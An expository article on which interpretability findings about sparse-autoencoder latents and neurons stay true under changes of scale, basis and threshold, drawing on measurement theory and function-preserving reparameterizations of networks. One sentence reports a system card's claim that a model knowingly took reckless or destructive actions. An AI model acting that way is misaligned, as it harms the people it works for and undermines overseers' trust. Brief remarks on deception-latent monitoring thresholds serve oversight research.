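# Which interpretability findings are invariant to arbitrary choices of feature scale and threshold

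## What choices stand between a network's activations and a finding about its features?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which numbers neural networks compute between input and output, and what those numbers represent. Its findings are often short claims, such as that one component of a language model responds to French text, or that another pushes the model towards refusing a request. To make such a claim, researchers have to choose things that the network leaves open, such as the scale on which to express a response and how strong it must be to count as one. Which findings stay true when researchers choose differently?

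### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the list, and every number computed along the way is an activation. A neuron is one position in the list. Neurons are natural to study when the architecture treats positions separately, for instance by setting each negative number to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls the positions a privileged basis in that case. Even then, a single neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars.

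In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer takes its input from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studies how models settle on an output language, mainly using Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream holds 2,560 numbers per token and runs through 34 layers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network is said to represent internally, such as being in French. The most common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across all the activations. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space with n dimensions can contain far more than n nearly perpendicular directions, so a network could represent many more features than it has neurons,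 which researchers call superposition.

The simplest tool for finding a direction is the linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the network uses it.

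A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It is a second network, and each of its units, or latents, has a strength and a direction. The encoder computes the strength a of latent i from the activations x, and the decoder rebuilds x by adding up the latents' directions d, each multiplied by its strength:

aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here w, b, c and d are numbers that the SAE learns. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x with few latents active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. (Many papers call the latents themselves "features", which assumes from the start that each one corresponds to something the network represents.)

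Steering means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, usually by adding the direction multiplied by a number called the steering coefficient. Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum observed strength, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. In a well-known example, one model identifies the indirect object of a clause using a group of attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens.

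### From raw numbers to a sentence about French

An interpretability paper might report that "this latent represents French text and is active on 4% of tokens". The latent is invented, but the finding is similar to real ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million latents in the model Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were each specific to one of 15 languages.

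Most of the choices behind a finding about a network's features are of three kinds. The choice of *units* (scale) determines how large a number represents a given strength. The choice of *coordinates* (basis) determines the directions along which researchers read the activations. The choice of *cut-offs* (thresholds) determines how a graded quantity becomes a yes or a no.

**Normalization of activations** is a choice of units. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one constant, chosen so that the average squared length of the vectors equalled their number of dimensions. They then trained with a sparsity penalty of 5, which they note is only relevant given that normalization. Multiplying by a single constant preserves the relations between tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) instead evaluates its SAE on centred vectors scaled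 to unit length, which discards whatever information the lengths carried.

**The basis** is a choice of coordinates. To a first approximation, nothing in the architecture singles out the 2,560 positions of Gemma's residual stream, and some changes of coordinates leave every output of the network unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose which directions to study, and their choice can greatly affect what they find. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, SAE latents detected 58 expert-annotated attributes, the directions of a random dictionary detected 19, and neurons detected 5. Choosing SAEs still doesn't determine a single basis, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different latents. Qian and Scherrer found a signal in Gemma that switches the output to English and acts like a single direction, but no set of SAE latents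 reproduced its effect, so a search confined to latents would have missed it.

**The unit of strength** is a second choice of units, separate from the normalization. Doubling a latent's strength everywhere and halving its direction vector leaves the rebuilt activations unchanged. Templeton and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining strength as a multiplied by the length of d. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses raw strength, ranking the latents for a language by their mean on text in that language minus their mean on text in the others. Doubling one latent's raw strengths doubles its score and can move it up the ranking. Andrylie and colleagues count how often a latent is above zero, so the unit doesn't affect their measure.

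**The activation threshold** is the cut-off above which a latent counts as active, and the 4% figure depends on it. Even a threshold of zero isn't neutral, because SAEs differ in which strengths they set to zero. Qian and Scherrer used both main types. JumpReLU SAEs zero any strength below a threshold learned separately for each latent, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths on each token. A latent in a TopK SAE can therefore become inactive because other latents grew stronger, with no change in its own response to the text. The overall rate of activity is also set in advance. The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama keep 32 of about 131,000 latents per layer, so an average latent is active on at most 0.024% of tokens, regardless of the text. At 4%, the French latent would be active over 160 times as often as the average.

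One reason to set the threshold above zero is that latents can be less specific at low strengths, as Templeton and colleagues found. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They also observed that rounding weak strengths down to zero can improve specificity without much loss in reconstruction. A higher threshold might therefore make "French" a better label for the invented latent while lowering the 4%.

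**The sample of text** falls outside the three kinds because it changes which facts are under study, while the other choices change how to express or classify them. Suppose the latent fires on 60% of French tokens and on nothing else. It then fires on 4% of tokens in a sample split equally among 15 languages including French, 30% in a sample that is half French, and none in an English sample. All three statements are true, and a reader can tell them apart as long as the authors name the sample.

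Sample size also matters when latents are rare. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as "dead" if it never fired in 10 million tokens, while the text-to-speech study used 1 million. A latent that fires independently on about one in 5 million tokens has an 86% chance of firing at least once in the larger sample and an 18% chance in the smaller one.

The last choice is **the cut-off for calling a label correct**. Usually, one language model reads texts on which the latent is active and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new text. Andrylie and colleagues report a median accuracy of 0.75 on whole sentences for their language latents, where guessing gives 0.5. Each author decides whether 0.75 is enough to write that a latent "represents French". *SAE-Audit* counts a name as verified when the predictions reach a Matthews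 correlation of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Whether a latent counts as "French" depends on further cut-offs. Andrylie and colleagues required a latent to be active on more than 10% of tokens and at least 98% of examples in some language, and they treated it as specific to every language in which it was active at least half as often as in its top language. Under this rule, a latent that fires on Spanish 45% as often as on French counts only as French, but with a 40% cut-off it would count as both. Such cases are plausible, since Deng and colleagues found that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also among the top two for Spanish. The 10% figure has become something of a convention. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses it to define "dense" latents, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic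 Structure* (2026) uses it with the 98% cut-off to screen language latents.

Giving reasons for a cut-off helps, but the reasons may support a range of values. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a model adopts, requires a latent to fire on at least 40% of samples before it counts as characteristic of certain tokens. The argument is that SAEs often split one feature among several latents, about 2.5 on average, so each latent should fire on about 1/2.5 of the samples. But splitting had not been measured for the exact SAE used, and averages for related SAEs ranged from 1.5 to 3, so the same argument could support any cut-off from 33% to 67%.

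### Five activations, three thresholds and a change of unit

An example shows how a unit and a cut-off interact. Suppose a latent has strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0 on five inputs. Halving the unit doubles every number.

| Active if strength is above | Original numbers: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 3.0 | Doubled numbers: 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.8, 6.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
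| 1 | 20% | 40% |

In the first column of percentages, the latent is active on 80%, 40% or 20% of inputs, depending on the threshold. These figures are consistent because each uses a different definition of "active". In the bottom row, the threshold is "above 1" in both columns, but the figure rises from 20% to 40% because the unit changes, even though the latent and the inputs stay the same. In measurement theory, a claim whose truth depends on the unit is not meaningful until someone states the unit.

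The top row is the same in both columns because twice zero is zero. Changing the unit doesn't affect a relative threshold either. At 10% of the maximum, the latent is active on 60% of the inputs in both columns. But the maximum depends on the sample. Without the input of strength 3.0, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.09, and 0.2 also counts as active.

Researchers can use algebra to prove whether a claim holds under every change of unit, or under every change of coordinates in a well-defined class. There is usually no such proof for cut-offs, so they have to vary the cut-off and see how much the finding changes.

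### Where the findings go

The choices behind percentages like these matter mainly because researchers use the percentages to compare models. One method trains a shared dictionary on two models and identifies the latents that belong to only one of them by applying a threshold to the lengths of their decoder directions. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, object that this makes "belongs to only one model" a soft decision for each latent. They instead train a dictionary on a panel of models, then fit a separate SAE to the part of a new model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This removes that threshold, but what counts as new then depends on which models are in the panel, so Wu and Che describe their main finding about Qwen 2.5 as relative to the panel.

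Monitoring raises the same issues. An alarm attached to a latent for deception needs a threshold, and a threshold set in one SAE's units doesn't apply to another's. Someone also has to choose which latents to watch, and choosing those with the best label scores can be unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same latents on repeated random draws of example texts. For three of the four scoring methods tested, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another at about the chance rate or below.

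Developers also present findings about internals as evidence in safety assessments. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic describes experimenting with SAE latents as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cites interpretability analyses to support the claim that the model is aware that certain reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. Such a claim needs some rule for how much internal signal counts as awareness.

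The people or systems that read such evidence may not catch the weak cases. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using a language model as the auditor. The model wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy and could cite SAE labels among its evidence. It cited 93% of the SAE entries it was offered, and 96% when Yoo swapped in the entries from a different passage. In 39 of those 60 reports, reviewers found the account of the policy largely correct but the use of evidence seriously wrong. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

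## When is a statement about measured quantities independent of the scale used?

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as how loud a tone seems. Its 19 members still disagreed when they published their final report in 1940, mainly about what "measurement" meant. The psychologist Stevens, who had co-designed the loudness scale they were debating, responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, which researchers can tell apart by asking which changes to the numbers lose no information. Measurement theory, which developed from this and earlier work, offers a test for claims such as "this latent is active on 4% of tokens".

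### From things to numbers

Measurement theorists treat measurement as a structure-preserving map from objects to numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that a relation between numbers is informative only to the extent that it reflects a relation between the objects. For example, an object at 60°C isn't twice as hot as one at 30°C, even though 60 is twice 30.

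Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, uses rigid rods as an example. Someone lays the rods side by side, sees which ones stick out further, and gives each rod x a number M(x) such that

M(x) ≥ M(y) exactly when x is not shorter than y.

It is also possible to place two rods end to end. If x∘y is the combined rod, the numbers can mirror this too:

M(x∘y) = M(x) + M(y)

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) divides measurement theory into two main problems. The *representation problem* is to prove, from how the measured objects relate to one another, that they can be assigned numbers that preserve those relations. The *uniqueness problem* is to find all the other assignments that also preserve them. An admissible transformation is a function that turns one of these assignments into another.

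The admissible functions for the rods depend on which properties the numbers must preserve. If they must preserve only order, any increasing function is admissible, such as squaring every length. If the numbers must also add up when rods are placed end to end, squaring fails. Rods of length 3 and 4 make a rod of length 7, but the squares of 3 and 4 add up to 25, while the square of 7 is 49. The only admissible function is then multiplication by a positive constant, which is a change of unit.

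Hand also describes an unusual way to combine rods, by joining them at right angles and taking the hypotenuse as the combined rod. Rods of length 3 and 4 then give a rod of length 5, and the squares of the lengths add up correctly. So the rods alone do not determine how the numbers may change. We also have to specify which relations the numbers represent, and the same is true of the strength of a latent.

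### Types of scale

Stevens classified scales into four types by their admissible transformations and treated counting as a ratio scale. A later refinement put scales with a natural unit, such as counts and probabilities, in a separate type called absolute. Several of the examples below come from Suppes and Zinnes.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | A statement that survives them | A statement that does not |
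| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal (text types coded 1 to 5) | Any one-to-one exchange of labels | "Code 3 is the most common" | "The average code is 2.6" |
| Ordinal (hardness of minerals) | Any increasing function | "The median stone in pile A is harder than the median stone in pile B" | "Pile A has the higher mean hardness" |
| Interval (Celsius, Fahrenheit) | x → kx + c, with k > 0 | "January was warmer on average than February" | "Today is 1.1 times as hot as yesterday" |
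| Ratio (mass, length) | x → kx, with k > 0 | "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" | "Stendhal weighed 150" |
| Absolute (counts) | Only x → x | "There are 7 people in this room" | None |

Fewer transformations are admissible further down the table, so more statements remain true under all of them. Stevens points out that the item at the median of a set stays at the median under any transformation that preserves order, but the item at the mean is sure to stay at the mean only under linear transformations.

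A percentage such as "4% of tokens" depends on the scale used, because the threshold that determines which tokens to count has a unit. This dependence is easy to miss because the percentage itself is a ratio of two counts and has no unit.

### The definition of a meaningful statement

Suppose the maximum temperature was 100°F yesterday and 110°F today. The ratio of today's maximum to yesterday's is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius, where the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 19/20, or 0.95, times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. Subtracting one temperature from another removes the 32 in the conversion formula, and the factor of 5/9 cancels in the ratio.

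Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if no admissible transformation of the measurements in it can change whether it is true. Roberts (2009) puts this more informally in slides on measuring pollution, saying that the truth or falsity of a meaningful statement is "not an artifact of the particular scale values used".

A false statement can be "meaningful" in the technical sense used here. Open Measure's dictionary entry *Meaningful Statement using Scales* gives the example of someone who claims to be twice as tall as an obelisk about 20 metres high. The claim is meaningful because it is false in feet, metres and every other unit. Suppes and Zinnes also concede that their condition for meaningfulness may be necessary but not sufficient, since some sciences have further requirements. In classical mechanics, for example, one might also want a statement to hold for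 observers moving at different constant velocities.

The definition applies to whole statements, so it doesn't forbid particular operations. It is meaningful to say that two objects together have more mass than a third. The same sentence about temperatures is not meaningful: 1 + 2 > 2 is true, but moving the zero point by one degree gives 0 + 1 > 1, which is false. Some statements about quantities on a ratio scale, such as mass, also aren't meaningful, because whether the sum of two masses exceeds the *square* of a third depends on the unit.

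Naming the scale makes an ambiguous statement definite. For example, "The ratio of the Fahrenheit readings was 1.10" is true, but Suppes and Zinnes remark that it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice, since no meteorological experiment could single out Fahrenheit as the correct scale. Similarly, an interpretability paper that states its units makes its claim checkable, though the claim may still depend partly on the choice of units.

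### Two judges with separate units

Statements that combine several scales need more care, because each scale may have its own unit. The measurement theorists Louis Narens and Duncan Luce give an example in which two judges rate two options, a and b. Each judge uses a ratio scale, and the two judges' units are unrelated.

| Option | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
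| a | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.45 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| a, with the scales multiplied by 10 and 2 | 20 | 6 | 13 | 10.95 |
| b, with the scales multiplied by 10 and 2 | 30 | 2 | 16 | 7.75 |

The arithmetic mean favours a in the original units and b in the new ones. To see why, multiply the judges' scales by any positive numbers k₁ and k₂. Option a has the higher arithmetic mean when

2k₁ + 3k₂ > 3k₁ + k₂, which simplifies to k₁ < 2k₂.

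The winner therefore depends on the relative size of two unrelated units. The geometric means are √(6k₁k₂) and √(3k₁k₂). Both contain the factor √(k₁k₂), so the geometric mean for a is always larger by a factor of √2, whatever the units.

All this assumes that the two units can change separately. If the judges had to share a unit, k₁ would equal k₂ and the arithmetic mean would always favour a. Roberts's fuller definition has the word "independently" in brackets with a question mark after it, and whether the comparison of arithmetic means is scale-independent in this example depends on that word. The unit of each SAE latent's strength can change separately, like the judges' units, so comparisons that average or rank raw strengths across latents can also change with the choice of units.

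Switching to geometric means doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose judge 2's zero point is arbitrary as well, and we add 10 to both of judge 2's original ratings. The products become 2 × 13 = 26 for a and 3 × 11 = 33 for b, so b now has the higher geometric mean, while a still has the higher arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is also zero whenever any value is zero, which makes it a poor summary of latents that are inactive on most tokens.

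### Fixed thresholds, quantiles and rankings

Let f be a latent's strength and t a threshold. A change of unit turns f into kf, and

kf ≥ kt exactly when f ≥ t.

"f is at least t" is meaningful only if whoever changes the scale also converts t. In the earlier example of five inputs with strengths 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0, doubling the strengths raised the share above 1 from 20% to 40% because the threshold stayed at 1. Moving the threshold to 2 brings the share back to 20%. The same reasoning works for any strictly increasing function φ, because φ(f) ≥ φ(t) exactly when f ≥ t. Similarly, Suppes and Zinnes treat "y = αx for some constant α" as meaningful for two ratio scales x and y, because α can take a new value when the units change.

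A threshold of zero needs no conversion when the unit of a ratio scale changes, but it may on an interval scale, where the zero point is also arbitrary. A threshold of 10% of the maximum selects the same values after a change of unit, but may select different ones after another increasing function is applied. For strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0, the threshold is 0.3 and the largest three pass. Squaring the strengths gives 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.81 and 9, so the threshold becomes 0.9 and only the largest passes.

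A quantile cut-off, such as "the top 40% of inputs", selects the same inputs (here, those with strengths 0.9 and 3.0) after any increasing transformation, because their order doesn't change. However, it fixes the share of active inputs in advance, so that share can't be a finding. The cut-off also depends on the sample. If five more inputs arrive with strengths above 4, neither 0.9 nor 3.0 is in the top 40% any longer. And if a latent is zero on 96% of tokens, its "top 10%" is not well defined, because more than half of those tokens would have to come from a tie at zero.

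Interpolation can also make a threshold depend on the scale. Statistical software often places a quantile between two observed values. If the threshold is halfway between 0.9 and 3.0, it is 1.95, and a new input of strength 2.0 counts as active. If the strengths are squared, the threshold is halfway between 0.81 and 9, or about 4.9, and the same input, now at 4.0, counts as inactive. Stevens wrote that interpolating on an ordinal scale is, strictly speaking, "wholly out of bounds".

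Researchers can also avoid choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive example outranks a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the inputs with strengths 0.4 and 3.0 are French and the other three are not. The French input is stronger in five of the six possible pairs of a French and a non-French input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An increasing transformation doesn't change any of these comparisons, so the AUROC stays the same.

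However, AUROC ignores how far apart two activations are. The French input at 0.4 ranks below the non-French input at 0.9, and this pair would count the same if the French input were at 0.89. The result also depends on which texts serve as negatives, and a rule such as "an AUROC above 0.8 makes this a French latent" reintroduces a cut-off.

### Why thresholds need a second test

An admissible transformation must leave the represented facts unchanged, as converting metres to feet does. Changing a threshold is not admissible, even though the threshold is a choice, because "active above 0.5" and "active above 1" are different properties. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1, with the strengths unchanged, removes the input at 0.9 from the active set. A change of scale leaves the active set the same if the threshold is converted correctly.

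Setting weak strengths to zero isn't an admissible transformation either, because it merges values that were distinct. In the French example, setting every strength below 0.5 to zero makes the French input at 0.4 tie with two non-French inputs that it used to exceed, and the AUROC falls from 5/6 to 4/6. So a criterion that needs no threshold can still depend on a threshold applied earlier, for instance inside an SAE.

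Findings need to be tested for both invariance and robustness. A finding is *invariant* if no transformation in a named class changes whether it is true. Algebra can prove invariance for all data at once. A finding is *robust* if it holds, or nearly holds, over a stated range of defensible choices. Researchers have to measure robustness on data, and the result covers only the range they tried.

A statement can be invariant to a change of unit without being robust to the choice of threshold, and vice versa. "Active on 40% of inputs, with a threshold of 0.5" is invariant as long as the 0.5 is converted along with the unit, but the 40% isn't robust to other choices of threshold. Conversely, a finding that latent A is active more often than latent B at every threshold from 0.1 to 10 is robust over a wide range, but if each latent has its own unit, multiplying B's strengths by 1,000 could reverse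 it.

If changing the threshold changes which of two groups has the larger share of inputs above it, comparing the groups' means requires more than an ordinal scale. This follows from Hand's point that if one group has the higher mean under *every* increasing transformation, the other group can't have the larger share above any threshold. For example, suppose the strengths are 0.5 and 0.6 on two inputs from text A, and 0.1 and 2.0 on two inputs from text B. Text A has the larger share above 0.3, 100% to 50%, but text B has the larger share above 1, 50% to 0%. Text B also has the higher mean, 1.05 to 0.55, but taking logarithms, which is an increasing transformation, gives text A the higher mean, −0.60 to −0.80.

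Hand adds that when algebra gives no general answer, researchers can sometimes explore the admissible transformations numerically for their own data. This is closer to a proof than an ordinary robustness check is, because the admissible transformations form a defined class. But for thresholds, someone first has to decide which values are defensible.

### Does the type of scale limit the statistics?

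Stevens wanted researchers to use only statistics that remain valid under the admissible transformations of their data. Under this rule, researchers should not average ordinal data. Many textbooks adopted the rule, some with charts for choosing the appropriate test, and statisticians have argued about it ever since.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collect the objections. One is a story Frederic Lord published in 1953, in which a professor who sells football shirt numbers is accused of giving first-year students unusually low ones. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway, arguing that their origin doesn't affect the arithmetic. The average does help to settle the complaint. But the complaint is about the printed numbers, so renumbering the shirts would change the facts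 in dispute. The story is therefore a good objection to banning averages of labels, but a much weaker one to the definition of meaningfulness.

Velleman and Wilkinson argue that scale type depends on the question as well as on the data. Their example is a raffle at a reception, where guests received consecutive tickets, starting at 1, as they arrived. The winning number was 126. One guest used it as a label, to check whether she had won, and then as a count, remarking that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. One of the authors held ticket 56 and concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. Their argument seems right, and it applies to latents too. A latent's strength can be used only to rank texts, or as an amount to add to a model's activations, and the second use needs more structure than the first.

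Another objection comes from the statistician John Tukey, who observed that an instrument with small calibration errors doesn't produce a perfect interval scale, but that treating its readings as ranks would discard most of their information. Suppes and Zinnes had a partial answer, which was to define scales within some small error ε of an interval scale and apply approximate versions of the usual statements to them. Velleman and Wilkinson go further and reject the view that meaningfulness is all or nothing, arguing that science couldn't proceed if it allowed only provably meaningful statements. Invariance is all or nothing by definition, but the reliability of an imperfect claim is a matter of degree, which robustness checks are meant to assess.

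Even Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson mainly object that prohibiting statistics by scale type doesn't work in practice, and later work has tried to identify when the prohibition is unnecessary. Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition*, for instance, uses a Bayesian analysis to determine when ordinal measurements can support comparisons between groups.

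The best reply to these objections is to restrict the conclusions people draw rather than the arithmetic they do. Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965), in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, proposed judging a statistic relative to the statements people make about it. Hand takes the same view. On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that one mean equals another, but not that two means add up to a third, so a rule that simply allows or forbids means would be wrong. Gaito (1986), a critic of Stevens's rule, considered scales irrelevant to the calculations but accepted that they matter when researchers interpret the results.

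Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, makes this more precise by separating statistical hypotheses, which concern the data from a particular experimental setup, from research hypotheses, which go beyond it. One example is the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 criticism of memory experiments. Even if the share of letters people recall falls more steeply in group A than in group B, memory itself may not fade faster in group A. If recall levels off when memory is strong, a small drop from a high recall rate could correspond to a large drop in memory strength. The averages are correct and the statistical test may be sound, but the inference to memory needs an extra assumption, such as that recall is a linear function of memory strength.

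According to Mayo-Wilson, a result on one scale implies the corresponding scale-free claim if the claim is meaningful and the scale is a permissible way of quantifying the attribute. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a race between two teams, finishing positions are not a permissible scale for time, but if every runner on one team beats every runner on the other, the first team must have the faster average time.

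An interpretability researcher who uses a latent's strength to draw a conclusion about how strongly a model represents French is in a similar position to the memory researchers. The researcher can avoid the extra assumption by using what Hand calls operational measurement, which defines the attribute as whatever the procedure measures. "Frenchness" would then just be the reading of one latent in one SAE. Any arithmetic on that reading would be legitimate because no alternative scale would exist. But the reading would be useful only if it predicted something else, and it wouldn't by itself support a claim about what the network represents.

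### Measurement theory for AI

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes applying these ideas to AI more widely. He argues that evaluations of AI systems often can't be compared because they rely on ad hoc metrics. He would start from relations such as "is at least as capable as", establish what kind of scale they support, and combine this with calibration standards from physics and methods from psychological testing. The paper outlines a research programme and does not yet present results.

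Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, deals with a problem closer to that of SAEs, which is that training can produce several different instruments for the same job. Two learned thermometers might both pass the usual accuracy tests and still disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all the models that a training procedure could legitimately produce agree on it, in every context where the quantity being measured is supposed to stay the same. (Machine learning researchers often use "robustness" for something else, namely whether a single trained model gives similar outputs when its inputs or environment change.)

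Under this definition, two measurements agree if they differ only by an admissible transformation of the scale. Two thermometers agree, for example, if their readings differ only because one uses Fahrenheit and the other Celsius. Checking whether two SAEs found the same thing in a network likewise requires setting aside differences of scale, and which differences those are depends partly on the network's architecture.

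## Which changes of internal coordinates leave a network's behaviour unchanged?

Some changes to a network's weights alter its activations but not its outputs. Such a change, from weights θ to θ′, is called a *function-preserving reparameterization* and satisfies f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x. These changes are natural candidates for the admissible transformations of measurement theory, because they seem to describe the same network with different numbers. The network's architecture determines which of them exist.

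### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer. Neuron j has input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ, and it sets negative numbers to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

y = a₁ max(0, w₁ · x + b₁) + a₂ max(0, w₂ · x + b₂) + …

The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping neurons 3 and 7, along with all their weights, leaves y unchanged. Neuron numbers are labels on a nominal scale. The swap can make "neuron 7 responds to French" false, but it doesn't affect whether some neuron responds to French.

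ReLU neurons also have no fixed unit. For any positive c, max(0, cz) = c max(0, z), so we can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by c and divide its output weight by c:

(a/c) max(0, cw · x + cb) = a max(0, w · x + b)

Here is a neuron with a single input, x = 2, before and after rescaling with c = 10.

| | Input weight | Bias | Activation | Output weight | Contribution to output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
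| Original | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 5 | −5 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1, the neuron is inactive in the original network and active in the rescaled one, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. A threshold of zero classifies the neuron the same way in both, as does any threshold on its contribution. Each neuron can be rescaled by its own c, so the raw activations of different ReLU neurons are in unrelated units and can't be compared directly.

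Not every activation function allows this rescaling. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives it for any function σ with σ(cz) = cᵖσ(z) for some fixed power p, such as the square of ReLU, where p is 2. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, lacks this property. GELU(1) is 0.84, but GELU(10) is about 10, not 8.4. Reordering GELU neurons still leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but rescaling them this way does not.

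Many recent language models use SwiGLU layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies two numbers computed from x:

output = d · s(g · x) · (u · x), where s(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The factor s(g · x) is the gate. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that multiplying u by c and dividing d by c leaves the output unchanged as long as the gate stays fixed. Rescaling g can't be offset in this way, because s(2) is 1.76 while twice s(1) is 1.46. Since u · x is linear, c can be negative, which reverses the sign of the unit's activation without affecting the output. So if "active" means above zero, whether a SwiGLU unit is active depends on an arbitrary choice, although the value of its gate doesn't.

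### Rotating the residual stream

Each layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream x through a weight matrix W_in and writes back to it through another, W_out. Let Q be a rotation, meaning a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles (the term here includes reflections). Its transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Now replace x with Qx, W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. The layer reads

W_inQᵀQx = W_in x,

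just as before, and it writes a rotated copy of its old output, so the stream stays rotated by Q at every layer. The last matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, absorbs Qᵀ in the same way.

If layers read the stream directly, any invertible matrix could replace Q, with its inverse replacing Qᵀ. Transformers normalize the stream first, however, which narrows the choice. The normalization used in Llama and Qwen models, RMSNorm, divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Rotation preserves length, so the division gives the same result whether it comes before or after a rotation. But applying the gains before or after a rotation can give different results. Suppose x is (3, 4) and Q turns it into (5, 0). Dividing both by their length, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor, gives (0.6,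 0.8) and (1, 0), which are still rotations of each other. Gains of 1 and 2 turn these into (0.6, 1.6) and (1, 0), whose lengths are 1.71 and 1, so no rotation can turn one into the other.

The normalization's gains can be multiplied into the weight matrices that read the normalized stream, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Any rotation of the stream's coordinates is then possible without changing the outputs. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, does this before it rotates the stream.

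LayerNorm, an older normalization used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the part of x along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). For (3, 4) it leaves (−0.5, 0.5), of length 0.71, but for (5, 0) it leaves (2.5, −2.5), of length 3.54. Subtracting the mean and rotating give the same result in either order only if the rotation leaves the all-ones direction in place. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, therefore uses all rotations for RMSNorm models but only those that fix the all-ones vector for a LayerNorm model. *SliceGPT* (2024) builds the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm and allows any rotation. Which rotations are allowed for a LayerNorm network therefore depends on whether the rewritten network still counts as the same network.

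If a researcher leaves the gains where they are, for example to keep a model in its released format, the only rotations that preserve its behaviour are *signed permutations*, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of any of them. Sweeney (2026) proves this in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. For example, coordinate 17 in one copy of a model might be minus coordinate 203 in another. The proof assumes that any two coordinates have different gains in at least one of the network's normalizations, and Sweeney found no exceptions in five public models. LayerNorm permits only reorderings and a flip of all signs at once, because flipping one sign changes the mean. When Sweeney applied the permitted changes to seven models, no output score changed by more than about 0.0001, whereas independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed one by 105.8.

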